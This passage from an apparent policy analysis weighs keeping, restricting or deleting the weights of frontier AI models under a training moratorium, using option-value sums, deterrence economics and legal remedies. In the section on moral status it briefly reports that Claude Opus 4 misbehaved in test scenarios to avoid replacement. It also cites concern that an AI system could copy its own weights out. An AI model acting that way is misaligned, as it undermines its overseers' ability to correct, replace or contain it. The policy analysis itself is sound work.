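The draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict research on algorithms as well as the size of training runs. Barnett expects that governments would need some such restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. If the restrictions worked, the first row of the table would be more accurate than the last, and the weights would keep more of their value.

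### What keeping the option is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed irreversible decisions, such as building on a wild area that nobody can restore. They showed that someone who expects to learn more should be more reluctant to take the irreversible step, even if they don't mind risk, because it removes the chance to act on the new information.

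Suppose that retraining a model would cost $1 billion and that there is a 30 percent chance the authority will later approve its use. If the authority deletes the weights, there is a 30 percent chance that somebody will have to spend the $1 billion again. Keeping them is therefore worth

0.30 × $1 billion = $300 million.

Now suppose the weights have a 1 percent chance of leaking each year and a leak would do $5 billion of harm. The expected harm is $50 million a year, so keeping the weights is worthwhile for about six years. If the authority doesn't expect to settle the question by then, it should delete them now. If a leak would do $50 billion of harm, the expected harm is $500 million a year, and keeping the weights isn't worthwhile for even one year.

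The $300 million figure is correct only if the model would be worth retraining. If using the model would bring only $400 million in benefits, nobody would spend $1 billion to retrain it. Deleting the weights would then mean losing those $400 million in benefits, and the option would be worth $120 million.

The calculation also assumes that retraining will always cost $1 billion. If the cost falls each year to a third of what it was the year before, the possible saving shrinks while the expected harm adds up, and keeping the weights is worthwhile for only about 16 months. If it falls to a tenth each year, the period is about 10 months. A leak might also do less harm if costs fall that quickly, because other people could soon build something similar.

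Leaks, like deletion, are irreversible, so Arrow and Fisher's reasoning doesn't automatically favour keeping the weights. Barnett argues that governments should protect their option to restrain AI later. Keeping a dangerous model in a vault preserves the option to use it, but a leak could undermine the larger option to restrain AI.

### Which numbers are guesses

Of the four inputs, only the retraining cost comes from market prices, and those are today's prices. The chance of approval depends on future politics and safety research. The yearly chance of a leak is a guess because nobody has a long record of guarding frontier weights against states. The harm from a leak is the least certain, since it depends on who gets the weights and what they do with them.

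The harm also has by far the widest range. A reasonable person might put the chance of approval at 10 percent or 60 percent, which changes the answer by a factor of six. Estimates of the harm could differ by a factor of a thousand. With the other inputs fixed, keeping the weights for one year breaks even at these leak risks:

| Harm from a leak | Highest yearly leak risk worth accepting |
|---|---|
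| $5 billion | 6% |
| $50 billion | 0.6% |
| $1 trillion | 0.03% |

In the invented custody example where four of five holders had to cooperate, the chance of wrongful release was 0.05 percent. With $1 trillion at stake, even that risk would mean an expected loss of $500 million, well above the $300 million the option is worth. No custodian could show that its real risk was that low, because measuring it would take thousands of years of experience.

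An authority that isn't sure how harmful a leak would be can't solve the problem by using its most likely figure. Suppose it thinks there is a 90 percent chance that a leak would do $5 billion of harm and a 10 percent chance that it would do $1 trillion. The average is

0.9 × $5 billion + 0.1 × $1 trillion = $104.5 billion.

The unlikely catastrophe accounts for 96 percent of that total. At a 1 percent yearly leak risk, keeping the weights would now be worthwhile for less than four months instead of six years. The result depends almost entirely on the 10 percent probability, so the authority should use its testing time to find out whether the catastrophic case is real. More precise estimates of retraining costs would barely change the result.

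Putting a price on a pandemic or on human extinction is arguably meaningless. For a model that might cause either, the authority could set a maximum acceptable chance of a leak and delete the weights if no custodian can credibly stay below it.

### How the moratorium might end

Keeping the weights is worth more if the moratorium is likely to loosen while they still have value. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considered how such an agreement could end and surveyed eight earlier treaty arrangements on weapons and the environment. None set out conditions for ending the whole treaty because it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly covered states that wanted to leave early.

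Finke recommends an agreement that ends after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on them by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or terminate it.

Under the first set of numbers, five years of storage would cause $250 million in expected harm, slightly less than the option is worth. Seven years would cause $350 million, more than the option is worth. A single extension would therefore make keeping the weights a mistake, so the authority should review its decision whenever the parties renew the agreement.

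The authority also has to estimate the chance that it will approve this model, which is lower than the chance that the moratorium will loosen. Finke expects the limit on computation to rise in steps. A higher limit might allow new training runs of the same size without making an old, dangerous model acceptable. If the limit has a 60 percent chance of rising far enough, and the model would then have a 50 percent chance of approval, the overall chance of approval is 30 percent.

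Finke warns that if the agreement has a planned end date, developers who expect it to lapse could use the remaining time to prepare for a rapid restart. A finished model in storage would make that easier. Finke would also let a state withdraw at four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. The notice period reflects how quickly a rival could build a large data centre, which has taken as little as four months. A state that could reclaim finished weights would not have to build one. If weights remain in storage, states that are likely to stay in the agreement should therefore hold enough shares of the key to stop a withdrawing state from reclaiming them.

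### Evidence and research

The option calculation leaves out uses of the weights that don't depend on approval. An investigator may need them as evidence, although not for every breach. Chip records can show that a developer exceeded its computation limit, but a dispute about what the model could do is harder to settle without the model. The developer might argue on appeal that the authority's tests were flawed, which would be very hard to prove if the authority had already destroyed the model. People harmed by the model might also need it to show what caused their injuries.

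One encrypted copy of the weights, held by someone other than the developer, would be enough, and the authority could delete it after the last appeal. If a model is too dangerous to keep that long, both sides could agree on a set of tests, run them together and sign the results before deletion. This would preserve less, because nobody could run further tests later.

The authority might also keep a small part of the model. If the model has 60 equal layers, one layer at 16 bits would be about 33 GB of the 2 TB. Keeping that layer could help investigators recognise a stolen copy if they later obtained its weights, but would not be enough to run the model.

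Safety research provides another reason to wait. In *On model weight preservation*, Häggström accepts that researchers benefit from access to old models, but argues that keeping one that turns out to have extremely dangerous abilities may be unacceptably reckless, because an outsider could steal the weights or an AI system could copy them out. A reader of the essay suggested an offline, high-security facility where researchers could study the model until a fixed deletion date, which would reduce the risk but not remove it.

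### Possible moral status

An AI model might also have interests of its own, which some people see as a possible ethical reason to keep its weights. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, promised to preserve the weights of every model the company releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as it exists. The reasons it gave were the needs of researchers, users' attachment to particular models, safety, and the models' possible welfare, which it called the most speculative. The safety concern was that Claude Opus 4 had sometimes misbehaved in fictional test scenarios to avoid replacement when it had no other way to object.

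Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights would not conflict with a lawful deletion order. The company's constitution for Claude, which sets out the character and values Anthropic wants its models to have, makes an exception for extreme cases such as a legal duty to delete. It also describes Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain.

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, writes in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026) that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer, and that training them to think they might be conscious could make them impossible to control. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control*, Microsoft would not adopt comparable welfare measures. On Suleyman's view, the moral argument for keeping weights fails. But his worry about control is about training, and an authority can store weights without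 training the model.

Even someone who takes AI welfare seriously may doubt that storage helps. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on Anthropic's promise, compares weights to DNA. Keeping a person's DNA and later making a new human from it would not keep the first person alive. The essay acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because weights also record a model's psychology. It still favours avoiding irreversible acts as a general habit, but it treats Häggström's objection as fairly compelling and suggests that a promise with safety exceptions would be more credible than an absolute one.

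Häggström also disputes the safety reason for preserving weights, arguing that if people have to preserve a model's weights to keep it from behaving dangerously, they should not have developed and deployed it.

The moral argument gives an exemption authority a reason to prefer custody when the risk is small and storage is cheap, but it is too uncertain to outweigh a real chance of mass deaths.

### The four options compared

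The table covers only the risks that differ between the options.

| Option | Reversibility | Remaining risk | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment ban | The authority can lift it in a day | The developer uses the model secretly, or a thief takes it | Lost service, and constant inspection of the developer's chips |
| Research-only access | The authority can widen or end access within days | Outputs or methods leak, or a researcher misuses the model | A secure facility, specialist staff and review of every export |
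| Custody | The holders can release the model within days if enough agree | Thieves get both the file and the key, a state misuses the model, or the holders lose too many shares | Guards, inspections and regular tests, but very little for storage |
| Deletion | Nobody can recover the model, but a new run may produce a similar one | Someone rebuilds it from the code and data | Retraining if approval comes, and the loss of evidence and research |

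An authority can move from any of the first three options to deletion, but not back. This favours starting with custody while the facts are unclear, unless the model is so dangerous that even a short delay would be too risky. The best option also depends on which of the four ways the exemption ended.

When the exemption has expired, a medical model that hospitals already use has a high chance of renewed approval, and a leak would probably do limited harm. If retraining would cost $20 million and renewal has an 80 percent chance, keeping the weights is worth $16 million. If a leak would do $100 million of harm and has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the expected harm is $1 million a year and would take 16 years to reach that value. This calculation excludes the benefit to patients while hospitals continue to use the model. A deployment ban with an exception for named hospitals would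 suit this case, as would custody with the national regulator.

**The run was unfinished.** The checkpoint from four-fifths of the way through the smaller example took 1,000 chips about 46 days to produce and, at the draft treaty's chip speeds, cost roughly $2 million to $3 million. With a 30 percent chance of permission to resume, keeping it is worth at most $1 million. If a leak would do $5 billion of harm, that justifies about a week of custody, and the checkpoint would also shorten the breakout time. Deletion is the better choice unless a decision is imminent. For a $1 billion run stopped at the same point, keeping the checkpoint would be worth $240 million, which would justify almost five years of custody as long as retraining didn't become much cheaper.

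**The developer broke the terms.** The breach doesn't make the model less useful to others, but it makes the developer a bad choice to hold the weights. Custody without any share for the developer protects the evidence during the investigation and any appeal. Afterwards, the authority could approve the model for a different holder or delete it. A deployment ban would save money on custodians, but the authority would have to trust a developer that had just broken an agreement. The terms of the exemption should address how the choice might influence future developers.

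**The model proved dangerous.** If a leak could cause a catastrophe, the expected harm from keeping the weights soon exceeds any saving on retraining. Suppose a leak would do $1 trillion of harm and custody reduced the yearly risk of a leak to 0.05 percent. Keeping the weights for a 90-day study would cost about $123 million in expected harm. That could be worthwhile if the study produced a safeguard against other models with the same ability, but not for general scientific curiosity. The authority should set the deletion date before the study begins. It should also lock up or destroy the training recipe, because a developer with a large cluster could otherwise rebuild the model quickly.

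## Writing the consequence into the exemption in advance

The calculations for choosing between the four options start from a model that already exists, so they leave out how the choice affects developers who haven't started training. If an authority usually spares expensive models, other developers will learn that spending more makes a model safer from deletion. Before training, when there is no valuable model to lose, it is easier to decide what will happen to the weights if the exemption is revoked.

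### Why authorities spare finished models

Economists call this a commitment problem. In 1977 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott illustrated it with houses on a flood plain. A government may prefer that nobody builds there and announce that it won't pay for flood defences. But once the houses exist, protecting them is worth the money, and builders go ahead because they know this.

An exemption authority could announce that it will delete the weights after any breach. But deleting a $1 billion model destroys something useful immediately, while the benefit (better behaviour by other developers) comes later and is hard to measure. Customers and investors will argue for keeping the model, and a developer that expects them to succeed has little reason to fear deletion.

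Courts face a similar choice when a building extends onto a neighbour's land. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025), a law article about orders to delete AI models, explains that courts usually let the building stand and award the neighbour money if the intrusion is small, removal would be expensive and the builder didn't know about the trespass. Wilf-Townsend would treat some models the same way, for example if a developer unknowingly trained on a little unlawful data and retraining would be extremely expensive. This is fair to an innocent developer, but a dishonest one could benefit from making its model expensive to replace.

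Regulators have sometimes left existing models alone. In 2023 the FTC accused Amazon of unlawfully keeping children's voice recordings and using them to train speech recognition. Wilf-Townsend notes that the order restricted the use of such recordings in future training but did not require Amazon to delete models it had already built. Texas asked a court to make Meta destroy face recognition models, then settled without that requirement. Neither outcome shows that the models were left alone because of their cost.

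The authors' lawsuit against Anthropic led to the destruction of pirated books but not of any model. This is also weak evidence of leniency, because there was a legal reason to treat the books and the model differently. According to the NALSAR Tech Law Forum, an Indian law school's blog, the judge had ruled that training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use.

### What each option encourages

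Even if developers believe the rule, they may adapt to it in ways the authority doesn't want.

A developer that expects revocation to lead to deletion has a reason to hide a copy of the weights before anyone starts looking. It could also publish the weights and then argue that deletion was pointless. Wilf-Townsend points out that a court order against Meta would not apply to the millions of copies of its Llama models that other people hold, because such orders generally bind only the parties to the case.

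Distillation into a permitted model is harder to detect. Training a student with 10 billion weights on a million answers of 2,000 tokens each takes about 1.2×10^20 FLOP, roughly 1 percent of the level at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires approval. The exemption should therefore forbid early release and distillation from the start, before any dispute arises.

Custody encourages developers to train now in the hope of release later. Suppose a run costs $1 billion and the model would earn $5 billion if the custodians released it. With a 30 percent chance of release, the model is worth $1.5 billion on average, so training it is profitable even if the developer expects to lose its exemption. The developer would also have a reason to lobby. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to satisfy any condition for loosening a moratorium, whatever the condition's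 purpose, and warns that lobbyists can organise around an expiry date. An authority could remove much of this incentive by ruling in advance that a developer who breaks the terms never gets its model back, even if someone else is allowed to use it.

Research-only access encourages companies to relabel commercial work as research. A company whose product is about to be shut down could propose a safety study that needs the same model, staff and servers. Relabelling could also begin with the original application, since the draft treaty allows exemptions for safety evaluations. Listing the permitted studies before training makes relabelling harder, as does having someone other than the developer operate the model.

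A deployment ban that still allows internal use encourages developers to train models for that purpose. Wilf-Townsend similarly argues that a company ordered to delete only its training data can keep much of the value by keeping its models, and can use them to train others. The exemption should restrict internal use from the first checkpoint, because by the time it is revoked the developer would already have gained much of the benefit.

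### When a breach pays

In its simplest form, the deterrence condition is

G < p × L,

where G is what the developer gains if nobody punishes the breach, p is the chance that the authority discovers the breach and acts on it, and L is what the developer loses if that happens. This assumes that the developer cares only about average profit.

Suppose an unauthorised run costs $100 million and produces a model worth $500 million to the developer, a gain of $400 million. If the chance of punishment is 50 percent and the only penalty is deletion, the expected loss is 0.5 × $500 million = $250 million, so the breach is still profitable. The authority would have to add a $300 million penalty to deletion for the expected loss to equal the gain. With deletion alone, the chance of punishment would have to exceed 80 percent to make the breach unprofitable.

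The result also depends on whether developers believe the authority will carry out the penalty. If the authority discovers half of all breaches but carries out the penalty in only half of those cases, p falls to 25 percent. The extra penalty would then have to be at least $1.1 billion instead of $300 million.

Taking away a wrongdoer's gains is not always enough to deter the wrong. Huang (2016) questions the assumption that more disgorgement, the surrender of wrongful gains, automatically increases deterrence. Wilf-Townsend accepts that a penalty may need to exceed the harm when some offenders escape, but argues that the penalty should still bear some relation to that harm.

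A large enough fine could deter as well as deletion does, but it doesn't protect the public, because the company may keep using the model after paying. Deletion also spares the regulator from calculating the right fine, although a regulator that relies on deletion alone can't vary the penalty.

### Why the penalty should have steps

In 1970 the economist George Stigler explained why penalties should rise with the seriousness of the offence. If a thief would lose a hand for stealing either $5 or $5,000, the penalty gives the thief no reason to steal only $5. Economists call this missing incentive marginal deterrence.

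If every breach leads to deletion, a developer that accidentally exceeds its computation limit by 2 percent faces no further penalty for exceeding it by 100 percent. It also has little to lose by misleading inspectors or hiding a copy, either of which improves its chances of keeping the model.

Suppose a developer is 90 percent of the way through a $1 billion training run when its engineers find that a configuration error has switched on an unapproved training method. The developer can't recover the $900 million it has already spent. Finishing the run will cost another $100 million and produce a model worth $1.5 billion to the developer. If it conceals the error, inspectors have a 40 percent chance of finding out.

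Under a uniform rule, any breach leads to deletion. Reporting the error therefore leaves the developer with nothing. Concealing it is worth, on average,

0.6 × $1.5 billion − $100 million = $800 million.

Under a graduated rule, a developer that reports an accident may go back to a checkpoint from before the error and continue, if inspectors agree that this solves the problem. Suppose they agree in 80 percent of cases, and that repeated training, delay and a small penalty cost $200 million. Reporting is then worth

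0.8 × ($1.5 billion − $100 million − $200 million) = $960 million.

If the developer conceals the error and inspectors find it, the developer loses the model and the $500 million it deposited as a bond before training. Concealment is now worth $800 million − 0.4 × $500 million = $600 million.

| Choice | Uniform rule | Graduated rule |
|---|---|---|
| Report the error | $0 | $960 million |
| Conceal the error | $800 million | $600 million |

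Reporting would become the better choice once the chance of detection exceeded 93 percent under the uniform rule, compared with 22 percent under the graduated rule. Most of this difference comes from milder treatment in this example, because reporting would still be better without the bond. The bond would let the authority be stricter, approving as few as half of the repairs before concealment became as attractive as reporting, compared with two-thirds without it.

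Milder treatment can't work the same way if the fault makes the model too dangerous to keep, because the honest developer would lose everything while concealment would still be worth $600 million. To close the gap, the authority could raise the bond to more than $2 billion or improve its chance of detection. It may also have to weigh the cost of compensating a developer that reports a danger.

### Taking away gains and protecting the public

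The legal debate on model deletion orders, such as the FTC's, can help in deciding which penalty fits which case. Lee (2025) argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* that people use the same term for two remedies with different purposes.

One purpose is to take away wrongful gains. If an embezzler puts $100,000 of an employer's money into a property that rises in value to $150,000, a court may give the employer the whole property. The other purpose is to protect the public from a harmful product, even if nobody did anything wrong. Carmakers began recalling Takata airbags, for example, before regulators knew why they were rupturing.

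Taking away a wrongdoer's gains requires an estimate of what they would have had without the wrong. Lee argues that they would sometimes have had a slightly different model rather than no model. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of Shakespeare's works, which would make up about 0.000009 percent of the training data reported for OpenAI's GPT-4. If using them had been unlawful, an order covering any model trained even partly on unlawful data would destroy all of GPT-4, while monetary disgorgement would take only the profit that came from the wrong.

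Wilf-Townsend proposes that courts first estimate how much of a model's value came from the unlawful data. If the share is small, they should order deletion only after considering how blameworthy the developer was, how much harm each side would suffer, and whether a narrower remedy would work. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, objects that estimating the model's value could undo one of the main advantages of deletion, that nobody has to put a price on anything.

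Hutson and Winters (2022), in *America's Next "Stop Model!"*, agree that deletion is a blunt remedy but consider it useful even when disproportionate, because companies will be more careful with data if they could lose the whole model over a mistake. They also expect clear violations to leave less room for political interference in enforcement. That second argument supports fixed terms in an exemption, whether or not they are harsh.

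#### An exemption that lapses without fault

Neither of Lee's purposes supports deletion when a developer has kept to the terms and nobody has found the model harmful. The developer had permission to train, so it gained nothing wrongfully by training. Wilf-Townsend would also give weight to outsiders who depend on the model, especially if it has medical value. But the exemption didn't allow profits from using the model after the permitted term, so the authority could let hospitals keep using it while limiting the developer to recovering its costs.

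#### A breach

The gain from exceeding a computation limit can be easier to separate than the gain from using unlawful data. Suppose the exemption allowed 5×10^24 FLOP and the developer used 6×10^24. A checkpoint saved when the developer reached the limit is close to the model it was entitled to have. The authority could leave the developer that checkpoint and delete everything produced after it. The checkpoint would probably perform somewhat worse than a model from a run planned to end there, because developers usually adjust the training settings towards the end.

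Going back to the checkpoint removes the gain but adds no penalty, so a developer with a good chance of escaping detection would still be tempted to breach the terms. The authority therefore needs the bond as well. If the developer lied to get the exemption, the whole model should be deleted, because the run would never have been permitted without the lie. Wilf-Townsend's test also allows a harsher remedy for a deliberate breach.

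Deletion can fail to punish the wrongdoer. Lee argues that the FTC's order against Rite Aid had little effect on the company, because other firms had developed the face recognition technology and Rite Aid wasn't in the business of building models. Similarly, if a cloud company secretly ran extra training on a developer's model, deletion would punish the developer and its customers but not the cloud company.

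#### A dangerous model

The case for deleting a dangerous model depends on the harm it could do, whether or not the developer was at fault. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Lee (2026) discuss alternatives to deletion, including fine-tuning and machine unlearning. Lee wants a range of remedies for AI similar to that for product recalls, which runs from a warning label through a repair to complete withdrawal. Fine-tuning and unlearning, like Anthropic's new classifier, would not protect against a thief who has the original weights.

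A recall also normally requires a pattern of failures. An authority can't wait for repeated pandemics, so it would have to act on test results. Harmless uses would stop too. In Lee's example, one language model runs both a biased recruitment tool and an email summariser, and deleting the model would disable both. Jotwell reports that Lee accepts such a remedy if the offence is bad enough or the potential harm great enough.

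### Terms to write into the exemption

No authority has adopted the terms below, and nobody has tested them together. They are inferred from the incentives and legal arguments above, and the numbers are only examples.

1. The developer may keep its three newest checkpoints and one permanent checkpoint for each twentieth of the run, all encrypted with a key that the custodians control. Any other copy needs written approval.
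2. The developer registers the hash, size and location of every checkpoint with the authority within an hour of saving it.
3. Until the authority approves the finished model, the developer may run it only for tests listed in the exemption. It may not release the weights or train another model on the outputs.
4. When the exemption ends, the default outcome in the table below takes effect immediately. Only a separate review board may change it, and only for reasons listed in the exemption. The amount the developer spent on training is not one of them.
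5. A developer that reports an accidental breach within 72 hours of discovering it, and before inspectors ask about it, receives the milder outcome.
6. The developer deposits a bond with an independent bank before training starts.
7. Every partner that will receive the weights or run the model accepts the relevant terms first. Each must keep logs, report breaches and certify the deletion of its own copies.

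| How the exemption ends | Default outcome for the weights | Share of the bond refunded |
|---|---|---|
| The term ends after a finished run, with no breach | Custody, while named users keep the service at cost for a year | 100% |
| The term ends during a run, with no breach | Custody until the authority rules on an extension, and deletion if it refuses | 100% |
| The developer reports an accidental breach | Deletion of all checkpoints since the breach began, with permission to resume if inspectors agree | 90% |
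| Inspectors discover a breach that the developer did not hide | Custody without a share of the key for the developer, then deletion after the last appeal | 50% |
| The developer hides a breach or a copy, or releases the weights | The same, plus deletion of the developer's derivative models and a ban on future exemptions | 0% |
| The model proves dangerous | Immediate custody, then deletion on a fixed date | 100% if the developer reported the danger, 0% if it hid it |

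The copy limit makes inspections easier. For a trillion-weight model, 23 resumable checkpoints take up at most 322 TB, compared with up to 28 PB for the 2,000 checkpoints in the earlier example. A hidden 500 GB copy would still be only 0.16 percent of the total, but inspectors would have far fewer files to check. The permanent checkpoints also let a developer return to a point before an error while losing at most a twentieth of the run in addition to the training since the error began.

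A developer that registers hashes of its checkpoints during the run commits to a list of its copies before it has a reason to change the list. But inspectors can't use the list to find copies the developer left off it. They should still load a few registered checkpoints at random to check for fakes.

The reporting deadline applies only to accidents, because otherwise a developer could break the terms deliberately, keep what it learned and then confess. In 1994 the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed that an authority can reward self-reporting without weakening deterrence by giving those who report a penalty equal to, or just below, the average penalty they would face by staying silent.

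A bond is more dependable than a fine because the money is already available if the developer goes bankrupt. It also gives the authority a lesser penalty than taking the model. According to Jotwell, the FTC's use of deletion orders accelerated after it lost monetary remedies in 2021, and deletion may have served as a replacement. An authority with no financial penalty might likewise order deletion for breaches that don't justify it.

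Partners need to accept the terms before they receive anything, since a later order against the developer may not bind them. Their customers also need warning that the model could be withdrawn. According to Lee, companies sometimes find out who depends on a service by switching it off briefly and seeing who complains. A register of the model's users would be a safer way to find the hospitals that need time to replace it.

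### Objections to fixed terms

Nobody can foresee every case before training begins. A model trained in breach of its exemption might be the only effective tool against a new disease, and automatically deleting it would then do more harm than the breach. The review board exists for such cases, but every exception it makes weakens the commitment to delete. Publishing its reasons would at least let developers see that the board kept the model because patients needed it, not because it was expensive to train.

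A rule set in advance may not survive a change of government. A legislature can rewrite it, and a court may refuse to enforce a penalty it considers excessive. Advance terms do make leniency harder to justify, because the developer knew the consequence when it started training, unlike a builder who crosses a property boundary by mistake. A rule in a treaty would be harder to change than one written by a single national regulator, though a state could still leave the treaty.

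Strict terms could also drive away the developers the exemption was meant to help. Wilf-Townsend warns that nobody would sensibly invest in a large model if one unlawful blog post could destroy it. The bond costs money even for a developer that does nothing wrong. At 5 percent interest, tying up $500 million for two years costs $50 million, which a large AI company could afford but a university hospital probably could not. Requiring smaller bonds for smaller, less dangerous training runs would reduce this problem.

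A bond may have no effect on a state-owned developer, because a forfeited deposit would only move public money from one account to another. Another state or an international body would have to hold the deposit. Even then, a government that wanted the model for military reasons might decide the model was worth the money.

All of these terms also depend on inspectors being reasonably likely to discover a breach. If the developer in the worked example thought the chance was only 10 percent, concealing the error would be worth $1.2 billion even with the $500 million bond, compared with $960 million for reporting it. The authority would need a bond of more than $2.9 billion to make reporting worth more than concealment.
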